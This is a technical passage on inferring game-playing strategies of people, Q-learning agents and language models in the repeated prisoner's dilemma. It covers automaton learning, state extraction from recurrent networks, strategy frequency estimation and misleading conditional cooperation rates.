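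Among players with fixed partners, one group had mostly mutual cooperation, another had mostly mutual defection, and the third had mixed outcomes. Many players took time to settle, and the researchers concluded that the first 25 rounds mainly captured learning. In one cooperative subgroup, players began by answering defection with defection and then cooperated for the rest of the game. Two other players both defected from about round 26 to round 75 before they managed to cooperate. Some subgroups resembled tit-for-tat (TFT) or win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS), but the players did not follow these rules consistently.

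These models describe phases of play better than they describe strategies, because a player who leaves a state can never return to it. They suit a player who explores and then settles on one way of playing, and could also describe the switch to defection by Das and Dube's language model. They cannot describe TFT as repeated movement between friendly and retaliating states.

Within each state, Montero-Porras and colleagues' models give the joint probability of the last round's outcome and the player's response. If cooperation after CD has probability 0.06 and defection after CD has probability 0.18, the player cooperates after CD 25% of the time, not 6%. The published diagrams omit combinations with a probability below 0.05, so the diagram for a group that always retaliated but faced defection in only 4% of rounds would show only cooperation after mutual cooperation.

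### Learning a machine by querying the agent

An observer who can choose the partner's moves can produce informative histories instead of waiting for them to occur. *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) introduced L*, an algorithm for choosing which histories to try next. The observer uses membership queries to learn what the agent does after a particular sequence of partner moves, and equivalence queries to learn whether a proposed machine is correct. If the machine is wrong, the answer to the equivalence query includes a sequence on which the machine and the agent differ. Angluin showed that these queries are enough to learn any finite-state machine of this kind exactly.

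L* is based on the idea that two histories belong to the same state if the agent would respond identically to every possible continuation. Marzouk (2020) explains in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* that the smallest machine has exactly one state for each such group of histories. L* looks for continuations that separate histories it would otherwise put in the same group.

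Suppose the agent plays tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after the partner defects twice in a row, and the observer doesn't know this. Lowercase c and d stand for the partner's cooperation and defection, and uppercase C and D for the agent's.

The observer starts with three membership queries and finds that the agent plays C at the start of the game, after c and after d. A machine with one cooperative state fits all three answers, so the first conjecture is AllC. An equivalence query then returns the counterexample dd, after which the agent defects.

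The observer adds dd and its prefix, d, to the list of histories, and checks how the agent responds after each history is extended by one more move. At first, the start of the game and the history d look the same, because the agent cooperates after both. But after one more defection, the agent plays C if the game has just started and D if the history was already d. They must be different states, so the observer adds a column that records the agent's response after one further d.

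| Partner's moves so far | Agent's next move | Agent's move after one more d |
|---|---|---|
| None | C | C |
| d | C | D |
| dd | D | D |
| c | C | C |
| dc | C | C |
| ddc | C | C |
| ddd | D | D |

The first three rows are all different, so the machine needs at least three states, which we can call "friendly", "warned" and "retaliating". The other rows complete the transitions. After c, dc or ddc, the agent is back in "friendly", and after ddd it stays in "retaliating". Every one-move extension now matches one of the three states, so the table is closed. It is also consistent, since no two histories chosen to represent states have the same row but different futures. The second conjecture is therefore tit-for-two-tats, and the equivalence query confirms it.

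Fitting the machine required the agent's responses to 11 partner sequences. Each game also shows how the agent responded at every earlier point, so four games with the partner sequences dddd, ddcd, dcd and cd provide all 11. The fitted machine also avoids a problem with memory-one estimates of tit-for-two-tats, which change with the partner even though the agent's rule stays the same.

In *Learning Models of Intelligent Agents* (1996), Carmel and Markovitch adapted this approach to opponents in repeated games. Their algorithm inferred a machine from the opponent's observed moves, without queries, and their agent then looked for the best strategy against that machine. This is closer to what an observer faces when they can play against an agent but cannot ask what it would do after an arbitrary history.

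### When the answers are incomplete or noisy

The equivalence query is the hardest part to carry over to a trained agent, because nobody can tell the observer whether the conjecture is right. Observers usually test the conjecture on many random partner sequences instead. Angluin's *Queries and Concept Learning*, also from 1987, compares equivalence queries with this kind of sampling. If a conjecture passes 300 independent tests, the observer can be 95% confident that it would fail on no more than about 1% of sequences drawn in the same way.

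That may still miss an important response. Suppose an agent defects only after ten partner defections in a row, and the observer tests the AllC conjecture on random ten-move sequences. Only one sequence in 1,024 would expose the error, so AllC would pass all 300 tests about three times in four. A partner that always defected would expose the error in the eleventh round.

An observer who knows the maximum number of states in the agent's machine can check a conjecture with a finite set of tests. If the conjecture has m states and the agent's machine has at most n, any difference between them must show up after some sequence of no more than m + n − 2 partner moves. For a three-state conjecture and an agent with at most five states, it is enough to try all 64 sequences of six moves. If the agent could have up to ten states, the observer needs 2,048 sequences of 11 moves. The method depends on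 knowing this maximum, and a recurrent network or language model doesn't come with a small upper limit on the number of states its strategy needs.

L* also requires each query to start from the same state. The observer can reset a language model by starting a new conversation with the same prompt, but has to restore the initial internal state of a recurrent network. If the reset failed, an agent playing grim trigger would defect in every query after the partner's first defection, and the observer would mistake most of its behaviour for AllD.

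The example above also treats the partner's moves as the only input. If the agent responds to its own past moves, including ones the experimenter has flipped, each step of a query must specify both players' moves. This gives four possible inputs per round instead of two, so the table grows.

Randomness in an agent's responses can add states to the fitted machine that the agent doesn't have. If an agent trembles in 5% of its responses, there is a 43% chance that at least one of the 11 answers in the example is wrong. Asking each question five times and taking the most common answer reduces that chance to about 1%, provided that trembles affect only the agent's actions and not its later state.

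Taking the most common answer would be a mistake if the randomness is part of the strategy. For example, rounding each of Semi-Grim's response probabilities to the more common action turns it into grim trigger and hides that the agent sometimes tries to restore cooperation. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) describes an extension of L* by Weiss and colleagues that learns machines with probabilities, using samples to compare the machine with the network.

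### Extracting a machine from a recurrent network

An observer with access to the agent's internal memory can try to extract states from it directly. A recurrent policy stores its memory as a list of numbers, h, which it updates after each observation and uses to choose an action. These numbers can vary continuously, so h may never take exactly the same value twice, even if two or three states are enough to describe the agent's behaviour.

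Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, reduced these numbers to a limited set of codes. They ran the trained policy and recorded its observations and internal memory. They then trained two autoencoders, one for the observations and one for the memory. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, and the middle-layer units in these two could take only the values −1, 0 and 1. The researchers inserted both autoencoders into the original policy, so that all information had to pass through the codes. If this changed the agent's play, they trained the combined network further to match the original policy's action probabilities.

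Each distinct memory code then became a state in a machine. Koul and colleagues ran the modified policy again, recorded which observation led from each state to the next, and used a standard algorithm to merge equivalent states.

They tested this method on seven sets of binary strings, where a network had to accept strings in the set and reject the others. Two of these tasks closely resemble strategies in repeated games. If 1 means that the partner cooperated, 0 means that it defected, and accepting a string means that the agent cooperates, then accepting only strings of 1s is grim trigger. The machines extracted for this task had 13 or 28 states before merging, depending on the size of the middle layer, and two afterwards. The other task, accepting strings that don't contain 000, is a rule that punishes forever after three defections in a row. Merging reduced the machines for this task from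 17 or 18 states to the correct four.

The method was less reliable when the codes missed information. For the set of strings with even numbers of both 0s and 1s, the larger middle layer produced the correct four states, but the smaller one produced 115 states and misclassified 4% of test strings. In the Atari game Breakout, the original policy scored 773 points and the best extracted version scored 423. Koul and colleagues traced the difference to rare situations. After clearing the first board, the player has to press a button to continue, but the extracted policy didn't press it and ran out of time. A partner's first defection could be just as rare in self-play between cooperators, so the compression could lose it just as easily.

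Merging states can hide these gaps. Koul and colleagues used an algorithm designed for machines with some missing transitions, and it can merge states if nothing in the recorded data requires them to be separate. Suppose an observer extracts a machine from a TFT agent that has only faced cooperation. The agent always cooperated in response, so its memory codes could all merge into a single cooperative state. The machine would look like AllC because the data contain no response to defection.

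Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, raised another objection, which applies even if the smaller machine plays identically. In Pong, the merged states included game situations that looked entirely different to a person, so the smallest machine revealed little about how the policy used its observations. Similarly, the smallest machine for suspicious tit-for-tat has one defecting state for both the opening defection and later retaliation. An observer who labelled that state "retaliation" would misread the first move, when there was nothing to retaliate against.

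Danesh and colleagues kept the larger machine and simplified it while preserving its decision points, the states where different observations led to different next states. They then removed branches one at a time, starting with the least used, and kept each removal if the agent's score stayed about the same. In one Pong policy, the choice between branches depended on a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds. The policy scored just as well without that choice. All seven Atari policies could ignore the screen and play a fixed sequence of actions with no loss of score.

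This is a useful warning against assuming that an agent relies on an observation just because its next move varies with it. But a score-based test would be misleading for a cooperative agent. Removing TFT's response to defection doesn't lower its score against a partner that almost never defects, and the method would try removing rarely used branches like this one first. An observer could use the test to learn whether retaliation improved the agent's payoff with the partners tested, but would need to keep the branch to describe the agent's strategy.

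The approach also worked less well in environments with more randomness. In Lunar Lander, a landing simulator, pruning only reduced one policy's decision points from 195 to 184. In versions of Atari with random events, different games mostly passed through different states. A repeated prisoner's dilemma has far fewer possible observations, which should help, but a randomising partner can still lead a recurrent policy through many distinct memory codes.

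Even when an extraction is good, we generally can't prove that the machine matches the network in every possible game. Marzouk and de la Higuera proved that, for a common kind of recurrent language model, no algorithm can always decide whether a model is equivalent to a given probabilistic machine. Their result assumes that the network can store numbers with unlimited precision, which real computers can't do. Limiting the comparison to a finite set of sequences makes it possible in principle, but the computation required can still grow exponentially.

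More recent research often fits a compact model to behaviour from the start. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (2025), Ji-An, Benna and Mattar found that networks with one to four units often predicted the choices of people and animals in reward-learning tasks better than standard cognitive models did. Because the networks are so small, researchers can plot how each outcome changes their internal state. In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior* (2025), Castro and colleagues used a language model to write and revise short programs, and kept those that best predicted choices.

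Both methods could take a partner's moves as input instead of rewards. A program could then express "punish for three rounds" in a few lines, with a counter in place of separate states. But if the partner never defected in the data, a preference for shorter programs would favour one that always cooperates over one that retaliates.

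## Estimating the mix of strategies in a population of agents

The methods so far describe one agent at a time. A researcher who trains the same algorithm a thousand times usually wants to know how many of the resulting agents play tit-for-tat, how many always defect, and so on. Economists ask the same about the participants in an experiment, and most use the strategy frequency estimation method (SFEM), which Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette introduced in 2011. The observer supplies a list of strategies, called the candidate set, and SFEM estimates what share of the population plays each one.

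### Scoring one agent against one strategy

SFEM assumes that every agent follows one strategy on the list but trembles with probability ε in each round, making the opposite move. To score an agent against a strategy, the observer goes through its record and counts the moves that the strategy would also have made, given the history up to that round. If agent i made N moves and F of them match strategy k, the probability of its record is

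P_i(k) = (1 − ε)^F · ε^(N − F).

James Bland's textbook chapter *Application: Strategy Frequency Estimation* points out that only the number of moves matching a strategy matters, not which moves they are. An agent's whole record therefore reduces to one count per strategy.

If 18 of an agent's 20 moves fit TFT, 12 fit AllC, and ε is 10%, the agent's record has probability 0.9^18 × 0.1^2, or about 0.0015, under TFT and 0.9^12 × 0.1^8, or about 0.000000003, under AllC. Each extra match multiplies the probability by 0.9/0.1 = 9, so the six extra matches make the record 9^6, or about 531,000, times as probable under TFT as under AllC.

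The odds of 531,000 to 1 depend heavily on the assumed tremble rate of 10%. They fall to 4^6, or 4,096 to 1, with 20% trembles and to about 161 to 1 with 30%. They also only compare TFT with AllC, and don't measure how well either one fits. An agent that matches TFT on 14 of its 20 moves and AllC on 8 gets the same odds, although it departs from TFT six times. A real TFT player with 10% trembles would do that about 1% of the time. The formula also treats trembles as independent, so if an agent defects in the last three rounds because the game is ending, those defections count as three separate mistakes.

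### From one agent to a population

Let φ_k be the share of the population that plays strategy k. The observer doesn't know which strategy agent i plays, so the probability of its record is the average of P_i(k) over the list, weighted by the shares. Taking logarithms and adding up over agents gives

L = Σ_i ln( Σ_k φ_k · P_i(k) ).

SFEM chooses the shares and the tremble rate that make L as large as possible, with the shares adding up to one. A common way to do this alternates between two steps. The first uses the current estimates to work out the probability that agent i plays strategy k:

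w_i(k) = φ_k · P_i(k) / Σ_j φ_j · P_i(j).

The second step replaces each strategy's share with the average of these probabilities over all agents, and replaces ε with the expected fraction of mismatched moves. Repeating the two steps never lowers L, but they can stop at a local maximum, so the observer should try several starting points.

In an example with ten agents, six records clearly fit TFT, two clearly fit AllC, and two fit both equally well because those agents' partners never defected. Starting from equal shares, SFEM's first pass splits the two ambiguous agents evenly, which puts the TFT share at (6 + 1)/10 = 0.70. The next passes give 0.74 and 0.748, and the estimate settles at 0.75, with the ambiguous agents divided in the same 3 to 1 ratio as the clear ones. This division is reasonable if agents met defecting partners at random, but it would be badly wrong if the AllC agents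 had mostly met partners who always cooperated and the TFT agents had not. If all ten records were ambiguous, every split between AllC and TFT would fit equally well, and the estimate would depend only on the starting shares.

Researchers rarely need to program this estimation themselves. stratEst, a free package for the statistics program R, stores each candidate strategy as a finite-state machine and carries out the maximisation. Bland's chapter gives code for a Bayesian version, whose prior pulls the share of each of six strategies towards 1/6. As a result, strategies that hardly anyone seems to play still get an estimated share of about 2%.

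The observer can estimate standard errors with the bootstrap, as before, but resampling whole agents instead of games and re-estimating the shares each time. Agents that trained together should be resampled as a group. As with a response that never occurred, the bootstrap gives a standard error of zero for a strategy that no record supports. But if 5% of the population plays a strategy, a sample of 54 agents still has about a 6% chance of including none of them.

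Even if the observer could identify every agent's strategy with certainty, the estimated share φ of agents using a strategy would have a standard error of √(φ(1 − φ)/N), as a cooperation rate does, but with N counting agents instead of visits. If the actual standard error is well above this, the excess comes from records that fit several strategies.

The observer can also use the probabilities w_i(k) to label individual agents, usually with each agent's most probable strategy. The estimated population shares have little influence on the label when an agent's record is clear. If SFEM had estimated 99% AllC and 1% TFT, the odds that the agent with 18 matches plays TFT would still be more than 5,000 to 1. When a record is ambiguous, the label mostly reflects what the rest of the population does.

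### What the population is

In an experiment with people, the population is the set of participants. For trained agents, the observer has to choose a population, and what the strategy shares mean depends on that choice.

Kasberger and colleagues use training runs as the population. Each run starts from a new random seed, so a 64% share for a strategy means that training produces it in about 64% of runs, not that any single agent plays it 64% of the time. The population could also be checkpoints, which are copies of one agent saved at different stages of training. But each checkpoint develops from the previous one, so 50 of them may contain only a few independent observations, and the shares will depend on how often the researcher saved a copy. With a language model, the natural population is often separate conversations that start from the same prompt.

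In that last case there is only one policy, but a mixture can still describe it if the policy settles on a strategy at the start of each game. Backhaus and Breitmoser call this a mixed strategy, and distinguish it from a behaviour strategy, in which the player randomises during the game. For example, a model that cooperates in every round of half its games and defects in every round of the other half has a mixed strategy, while one that flips a coin each round has a behaviour strategy. Both cooperate 50% of the time, but in ten-round games the coin-flipper makes the same move throughout in only one game out of 512, on average. If the observer treats each game as a separate member of the population, SFEM correctly describes the first model as half AllC and half AllD. For the second, it would estimate a tremble rate close to 50%, a sign that neither strategy fits.

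A deterministic policy that starts every game from the same prompt can't mix strategies in either sense. If SFEM splits the policy's games between two strategies, then either the policy's real strategy isn't among the candidates or some of the game records fit both strategies equally well.

### Strategies missing from the list

Because the shares must add up to one, every agent counts towards some strategy on the list. In an extreme case described by Backhaus and Breitmoser, the list contains only AllD and TFT, and SFEM divides the whole population between those two even if nobody plays either.

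Kasberger and colleagues show how large the effect can be for Q-learning agents. For each treatment, they ran SFEM once with a list of 25 strategies and once with only those that at least 5% of people had played. In the treatment where cooperation was most attractive, the estimated tremble rate was 1% with the full list and 35% with the shorter one. The second estimate was higher because most of the agents played a strategy that people don't use, so SFEM counted their departures from the listed strategies as errors.

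If agents never randomise, the tremble rate would be zero if the list contained every strategy in the population, so a higher rate is a sign that some are missing. Q-learning agents with one round of memory had estimated tremble rates of at most 2% on the long list of 25 strategies, but the rates reached 16% and 17% for agents with three rounds of memory and strong incentives to cooperate. Those agents were just as deterministic, so about one in six of their moves came from rules that the listed strategies don't describe.

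A low tremble rate is only weak evidence that the list of strategies is complete. If grim trigger is missing from the list and no partner returns to cooperation after defecting, grim trigger players will be counted as TFT players with no mismatches. Adding strategies helps only if they can be distinguished in the records. Otherwise, the estimate will split one share among similar strategies more or less arbitrarily, and the observer does better to report the total for the group.

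### Unequal tremble rates

The basic method assumes that every agent trembles at the same rate, which can change an agent's label. Consider a record of 20 moves in which 17 fit AllD and 16 fit TFT. If both strategies tremble 10% of the time, the record is nine times as likely under AllD as under TFT. But if AllD players in this population tremble 1% of the time and TFT players 20%, three mistakes are very unlikely for an AllD player and four are normal for a TFT player. The record is then about 53 times as likely under TFT.

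Bland (2020), in *Heterogeneous trembles and model selection in the strategy frequency estimation method*, compared 60 versions of SFEM and selected one in which the distribution of tremble rates differs between strategies. Letting tremble rates vary may still have little effect on the estimated strategy shares. In his textbook chapter, Bland lets them vary from person to person in Dal Bó and Fréchette's six original treatments, and no share moves by more than about four percentage points.

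The effect could be larger in a population of language models. Some models follow a recognisable rule almost perfectly, while others depart from every listed strategy in a fifth of rounds. A shared tremble rate would be too high for the first group and too low for the second. Estimating each model separately avoids this mismatch.

### Do players randomise?

Researchers disagree more about whether the list should include strategies that randomise. *Mixed Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Romero and Rosokha, 2023) points to two incompatible estimates from one treatment in Dal Bó and Fréchette's data. One team used a list of deterministic strategies and estimated that 55% of participants played tit-for-tat. Breitmoser allowed for randomising and estimated that 90% played Semi-Grim.

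Short records make it hard to tell a mix of deterministic strategies from a single randomising one. If 30% of a population plays AllC and 70% plays grim trigger, people will cooperate after 30% of CD rounds, and they will do the same if everyone randomises with probability 0.3. The two populations differ in whether each person always makes the same choice after CD. A randomiser who reaches CD only twice will make the same choice both times with probability 0.58, so most of these randomisers will look deterministic. After ten visits, the probability of ten identical choices is below 3%, but few people in experiments reach CD that often.

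Romero and Rosokha tried to avoid the problem by asking people for their strategies. Participants set a probability of cooperating on the first move and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The computer played 20 games for them with these probabilities, and they could then change the probabilities before it played 20 more. Games lasted 20 rounds on average.

Of the 124 participants, 83 ended with a strategy that randomised in at least one situation, but none had built Semi-Grim. Only ten people matched it even when Romero and Rosokha allowed every probability to be off by up to 25 percentage points. A more typical randomiser cooperated after 95% of CC rounds, 25% of CD, 60% of DC and 10% of DD. This is a softened version of TFT, because it cooperates more often after the partner cooperated than after the partner defected. Another 37 people built TFT, grim trigger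 or AllD exactly. Between the two sets of games, 48 people made their strategies less random and 24 made them more random.

Romero and Rosokha then ignored the stated strategies and estimated the mix from the moves alone, which are all an observer normally has. Using a list of deterministic strategies, they correctly identified TFT, grim trigger and AllD as the most common, but counted many of the softened TFT players as TFT. Using Breitmoser's list, which includes randomising strategies, they estimated that 35% of the population played Semi-Grim, although nobody had built that strategy.

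The result has two explanations. That list ignored the first move, so Semi-Grim could fit people whether they opened with cooperation or defection. Also, about 80% of rounds followed CC or DD, where Semi-Grim behaves much like grim trigger or TFT, and its one adjustable probability could fit the remaining rounds. The people the estimate labelled Semi-Grim had actually built strategies close to grim trigger, TFT and even AllD.

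Backhaus and Breitmoser object that people who commit to one strategy for many games face different incentives from people who choose round by round, since the result averages out over hundreds of decisions. People may also prefer a simple strategy because its earnings are easier to work out. Romero and Rosokha's own data give this objection some support. When participants still chose each move themselves, they cooperated after 35% of CD rounds, close to Semi-Grim's 30%. In the last 20 games, their programmed strategies cooperated after 12% of CD rounds. Romero and Rosokha suggest that incentives, deliberation and learning could all have contributed to the difference.

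Backhaus and Breitmoser instead compare the two kinds of strategy on ordinary play. In the 2024 working paper, they reanalysed 145,000 decisions from 12 experiments with 32 treatments. To favour deterministic strategies, they searched a vast number of combinations for the best one in each treatment and let people randomise in the first round or switch strategies between games. Even so, a model with just three types fitted significantly better. Its types were people who nearly always defect and the two types of Semi-Grim cooperator mentioned earlier.

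They still did so among inexperienced players when Backhaus and Breitmoser fixed the Semi-Grim responses in advance at Breitmoser's earlier averages, but with experienced players the advantage was slight. The fixed Semi-Grim has no adjustable probability to absorb other strategies and it includes the first move, so it avoids both problems that Romero and Rosokha found. In the published version of their paper, Backhaus and Breitmoser add that changing the game mainly changes how many people belong to each type and has much less effect on how cooperators continue.

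Together, the two studies make it likely that many people randomise when they choose round by round. They don't show that each person cooperates equally often after CD and DC. That equality distinguishes Semi-Grim from softened TFT and affects whether the pattern counts as reciprocity. Semi-Grim could fit the population well even if one group cooperated more after CD and another more after DC.

The observer can usually check directly whether a trained agent randomises. A Q-table always prescribes the same move in the same state, so the list of strategies needs only deterministic ones. The observer can give a language model the same history many times, see whether its answer varies, and then decide whether the list needs randomising strategies.

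### Q-learning agents compared with people

Kasberger and colleagues provide the most thorough estimate for trained agents, and they could check it because they knew what every agent would do. They ran 12 treatments, combining three rewards for mutual cooperation (R = 32, 40 or 48) with four continuation probabilities (δ = 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 0.95). The other payoffs were T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12. In each treatment they trained 1,000 pairs of Q-learning agents with one round of memory, usually until neither agent's preferred moves had changed for 100 million rounds.

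They then classified the agents both by reading each agent's four responses from its Q-table and by applying SFEM to its moves, as an observer without access to the table would have to. Two frozen agents that never err soon repeat the same few states, so their ordinary play would not have been enough for SFEM to classify them. The researchers therefore let each pair play 50 rounds and forced one agent to deviate three times, starting around round 20 on average. They used only the other agent's moves after that point.

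The next table gives the results for five treatments as percentages of agents, with the Q-table reading first and the SFEM estimate second.

| Treatment | AllD | AllC | TFT | WSLS | Cooperates only after DD | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.75, R = 48 | 47.2 / 48.6 | 2.2 / 4.4 | 1.1 / 2.2 | 4.4 / 4.4 | 37.8 / 37.8 | 7.3 / 2.6 |
| δ = 0.90, R = 32 | 67.5 / 79.7 | 1.7 / 3.2 | 5.3 / 3.7 | 1.2 / 1.2 | 0.1 / 0.4 | 24.2 / 11.7 |
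| δ = 0.90, R = 40 | 43.1 / 47.8 | 6.1 / 8.9 | 6.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 18.7 | 7.2 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 9.2 |
| δ = 0.90, R = 48 | 3.3 / 3.8 | 10.6 / 11.9 | 8.1 / 10.2 | 15.3 / 15.6 | 56.2 / 56.2 | 6.5 / 2.2 |
| δ = 0.95, R = 48 | 3.1 / 3.8 | 7.1 / 10.3 | 6.0 / 7.3 | 9.9 / 10.1 | 64.2 / 64.2 | 9.7 / 4.2 |

Kasberger and colleagues call the differences between the two methods few and minor. That is fair for WSLS and for the rule that cooperates only after DD, where the methods differ by at most half a percentage point in every treatment, but the 12-point gap for AllD at δ = 0.90 and R = 32 is harder to call minor. The TFT columns are not quite comparable, because the table reading includes agents that play TFT but open with defection, which SFEM counts separately.

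The gap probably arises because an agent that defects in every round only ever visits DC and DD. Two of the other possible rules match AllD in those two states and differ only after CC or CD. Agents with these rules are classified as "Other" from their Q-tables, but as AllD by SFEM, because they always defect in play. Similarly, an agent that cooperates after both CC and CD never reaches the states that follow its own defection, so SFEM classifies it as AllC whatever its Q-table prescribes there. The forced deviations showed only how an agent responded to its partner, not how it would have responded after a deviation of its own.

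The rule that cooperates only after DD, which the researchers call win-shift-lose-shift, is an odd one to learn because its cycle of CC and DD averages 36.5 points a round at R = 48, compared with 48 for steady cooperation, and either agent could earn more by defecting after DD. Kasberger and colleagues suggest that the rule starts with two agents that defect in every state. As they keep earning 25, their estimate for defecting after DD can fall below their estimate for cooperating. If both switch to cooperating at about the same time, they earn R, which reinforces the switch. They rarely visit DC afterwards, so they don't learn that exploiting the partner would earn more.

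The mistake loses few points when R is high, which may be why the rule is so common there. Defecting after DD would gain an agent only 2 points every second round at R = 48, but 10 points at R = 40 and 18 at R = 32. At δ = 0.95, the rule's share falls from 64% to 9% to 2% across these three values of R. More exploration also reduces the rule's share. In the four treatments with the strongest incentives to cooperate, WSLS became the most common strategy once the researchers raised the expected number of random trials of each table entry from 20 to 100 or more.

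People play differently from the agents in those four treatments. SFEM assigns between 83% and 95% of people to TFT, grim trigger and close relatives such as tit-for-two-tats, and none to WSLS or win-shift-lose-shift. People also cooperated more. At δ = 0.75 and R = 40, people cooperated in about 60% of rounds and the agents in 0.35%. At δ = 0.90 and R = 48, people cooperated in 89% of rounds and the agents in 66%. When the agents explored much more, they cooperated slightly more than people, but only when both δ and R were high.

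The human estimates in this comparison come from fitting lists of deterministic strategies, so they are subject to the dispute about whether people randomise. If Backhaus and Breitmoser are right, many of the people whom SFEM divided between TFT and grim trigger were playing the same strategy. The human and agent populations would still differ, because WSLS and win-shift-lose-shift both cooperate after DD, which people rarely do.

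How agents were matched during training mattered as much as the payoffs. In the main experiment, each agent trained with one partner in a single endless game, while the people changed partners after every game. When Kasberger and colleagues divided training into separate games but kept the pairs together, the results barely changed. Only rematching within groups of ten replaced win-shift-lose-shift with grim trigger, and it kept cooperation below 10% except at δ = 0.95 with R = 40 or 48. The difference therefore seems to come from changing partners, although the groups of ten also trained for longer, and the researchers don't rule that out as an explanation. Either way, the shares describe agents trained under a particular procedure, including its matching rule, so an observer can't assume they hold for Q-learning in general.

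### People playing a language model

Researchers soon applied SFEM to language models too. Kasberger and colleagues had two GPT-3.5 agents play each other in a 2023 version of their paper, and Fontana and colleagues used the method in 2024. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) estimated the mix of strategies on both sides when people play a language model. In their experiment, 180 people, who knew they were playing an AI, each played seven games against GPT-5.2. Each game ended with probability 0.2 after each round, and the seven games totalled 30 rounds. Some participants could chat with the model before each game, some before every round, and some not at all. Another 54 people played one another and could chat before every round.

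Chat raised people's cooperation with GPT-5.2 from 49% of rounds to 84% when they chatted before each game and 85% when they chatted before every round. The table shows the estimated percentage of each strategy. T2 punishes a defection for two rounds.

| Player and setting | AllD | AllC | TFT | Grim trigger | WSLS | T2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People against GPT-5.2, no chat | 40 | 6 | 9 | 40 | 5 | 0 |
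| People against GPT-5.2, chat before each game | 2 | 14 | 8 | 56 | 12 | 8 |
| People against GPT-5.2, chat before every round | 6 | 40 | 0 | 12 | 21 | 21 |
| People against people, chat before every round | 5 | 15 | 40 | 28 | 8 | 5 |
| GPT-5.2, no chat | 0 | 0 | 90 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2, chat before each game | 0 | 5 | 47 | 43 | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-5.2, chat before every round | 0 | 23 | 64 | 0 | 12 | 0 |

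Anwar and Georgalos conclude that, with the same opportunities to chat, people reciprocate with another person but cooperate unconditionally with an AI. They warn that the data are only weak evidence of this difference, because the cooperative strategies can be told apart only in rounds after a defection. Those made up 47% of rounds without chat, but only 16% when people could chat with GPT-5.2.

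The standard errors reflect this. Without chat, the AllD share of 40% has a standard error of 6.9 points, barely more than the 6.7 that 54 perfectly classified people would give. The AllC share with chat before every round is also 40%, from the same number of people, but its standard error is 11.9 points, which is what only 17 perfectly classified people would give. The fall in TFT compared with play between people is statistically clear (p = 0.001), but the rise in AllC is not (p = 0.062). The evidence that people were less inclined to play TFT with the AI is therefore stronger than the evidence that they cooperated unconditionally.

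The pattern of defections adds to the doubt. Cooperation broke down in 32% of the games with chat before every round, and the human defected first in 95% of those, so most of GPT-5.2's defections were responses to a human's. A human who tries defecting, accepts the retaliation and goes back to cooperating will look like an AllC player who trembled once. SFEM can't distinguish that person from one who would also keep cooperating after an unprovoked defection by GPT-5.2, because it hardly ever made one.

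The clearest estimate for the model is 90% TFT in the setting without chat, where people defected often. Anwar and Georgalos used one fixed version of GPT-5.2, and they attribute the different mixes in the other two settings to the histories of play it encountered, not to a change in its strategy. That may be right, since TFT and grim trigger differ only if a partner who has defected starts to cooperate again. But the chat was also part of the model's input, and producing a message that states a rule may well change how the model then plays. The estimates can't separate these two explanations.

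The chat messages provide a partial check on the SFEM estimates. When GPT-5.2 stated a rule, it was a reciprocal or trigger strategy 98% of the time, which agrees with the 90% share that SFEM assigns to TFT and grim trigger when there is a chat before each game. The messages don't provide similar support for the estimate that 40% of people playing people use TFT. Those messages were typically two words long, and none stated a reciprocal or trigger strategy.

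## When conditional cooperation rates mislead about reciprocity

Researchers often summarise an agent with two conditional cooperation rates, one for rounds after its partner cooperated and one for rounds after its partner defected. The first rate can be much higher even in records where no agent responds to its partner, so the gap does not by itself show that the agent rewards cooperation and punishes defection.

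### A habit that looks like reciprocity

Consider an agent that repeats its own last move 90% of the time and switches the other 10%, whatever its partner does. Its partner plays TFT, so the partner's move in any round is the agent's own move from the round before. If the partner has just cooperated, the agent must have cooperated two moves ago. It will cooperate again if it repeats itself twice or switches twice, which has probability

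0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

When the partner has just defected, the agent cooperates only if it switches exactly once, which has probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18.

An observer who looked only at the partner's last move would estimate a degree of reciprocity of 0.64. The fitted reactive strategy would cooperate in 82% of rounds against AllC and 18% against AllD, but the agent would cooperate in 50% of rounds against both.

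The observer can remove the effect by holding the agent's own last move fixed. In 1,000 rounds, the expected counts are as follows.

| Last-round state | Visits | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| CC | 450 | 0.90 |
| CD | 50 | 0.90 |
| DC | 50 | 0.10 |
| DD | 450 | 0.10 |

The partner's move now makes no difference, but the comparison depends on the two rare states. The difference between the CC and CD rates has a standard error of about 0.045, so a small response could easily go undetected in 1,000 rounds.

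Holding one past move fixed isn't always enough. Suppose the agent instead copies its own move from two rounds earlier 90% of the time. Against TFT, that move is always the same as the partner's last move, so the four rates are (0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1), the same as for a TFT player with 10% trembles. No analysis of these games can separate the two explanations, so the observer needs a partner whose moves don't simply repeat the agent's, or an experiment that changes the partner's move.

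### Pooling agents that ignore their partners

The second case involves no habit. Suppose an observer has logs from equal numbers of AllC and AllD pairs in self-play, and every agent trembles in 5% of rounds. An AllC pair is in CC in 0.95² = 90.25% of rounds and an AllD pair in only 0.25%, so a round that follows CC almost certainly comes from an AllC pair. The state CD requires one tremble in either kind of pair and occurs in 4.75% of rounds in both. The pooled rates are therefore

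- p_CC = (0.9025 × 0.95 + 0.0025 × 0.05) / 0.905 ≈ 0.95
- p_CD = (0.0475 × 0.95 + 0.0475 × 0.05) / 0.095 = 0.50.

By the same reasoning, p_DC is 0.50 and p_DD is about 0.05. The pooled vector (0.95, 0.50, 0.50, 0.05) looks like Semi-Grim, even though every agent in the data plays an unconditional strategy.

Holding the agent's own last move fixed doesn't help. After its own cooperation, an agent still seems to cooperate 95% of the time if its partner cooperated and 50% if its partner defected. The partner's move predicts the agent's next move because it is evidence about which kind of pair the round came from. The observer has to either use a mixture model that allows for different types or estimate the rates separately for each agent, which gives about 0.95 in every state for an AllC agent and 0.05 for an AllD agent.

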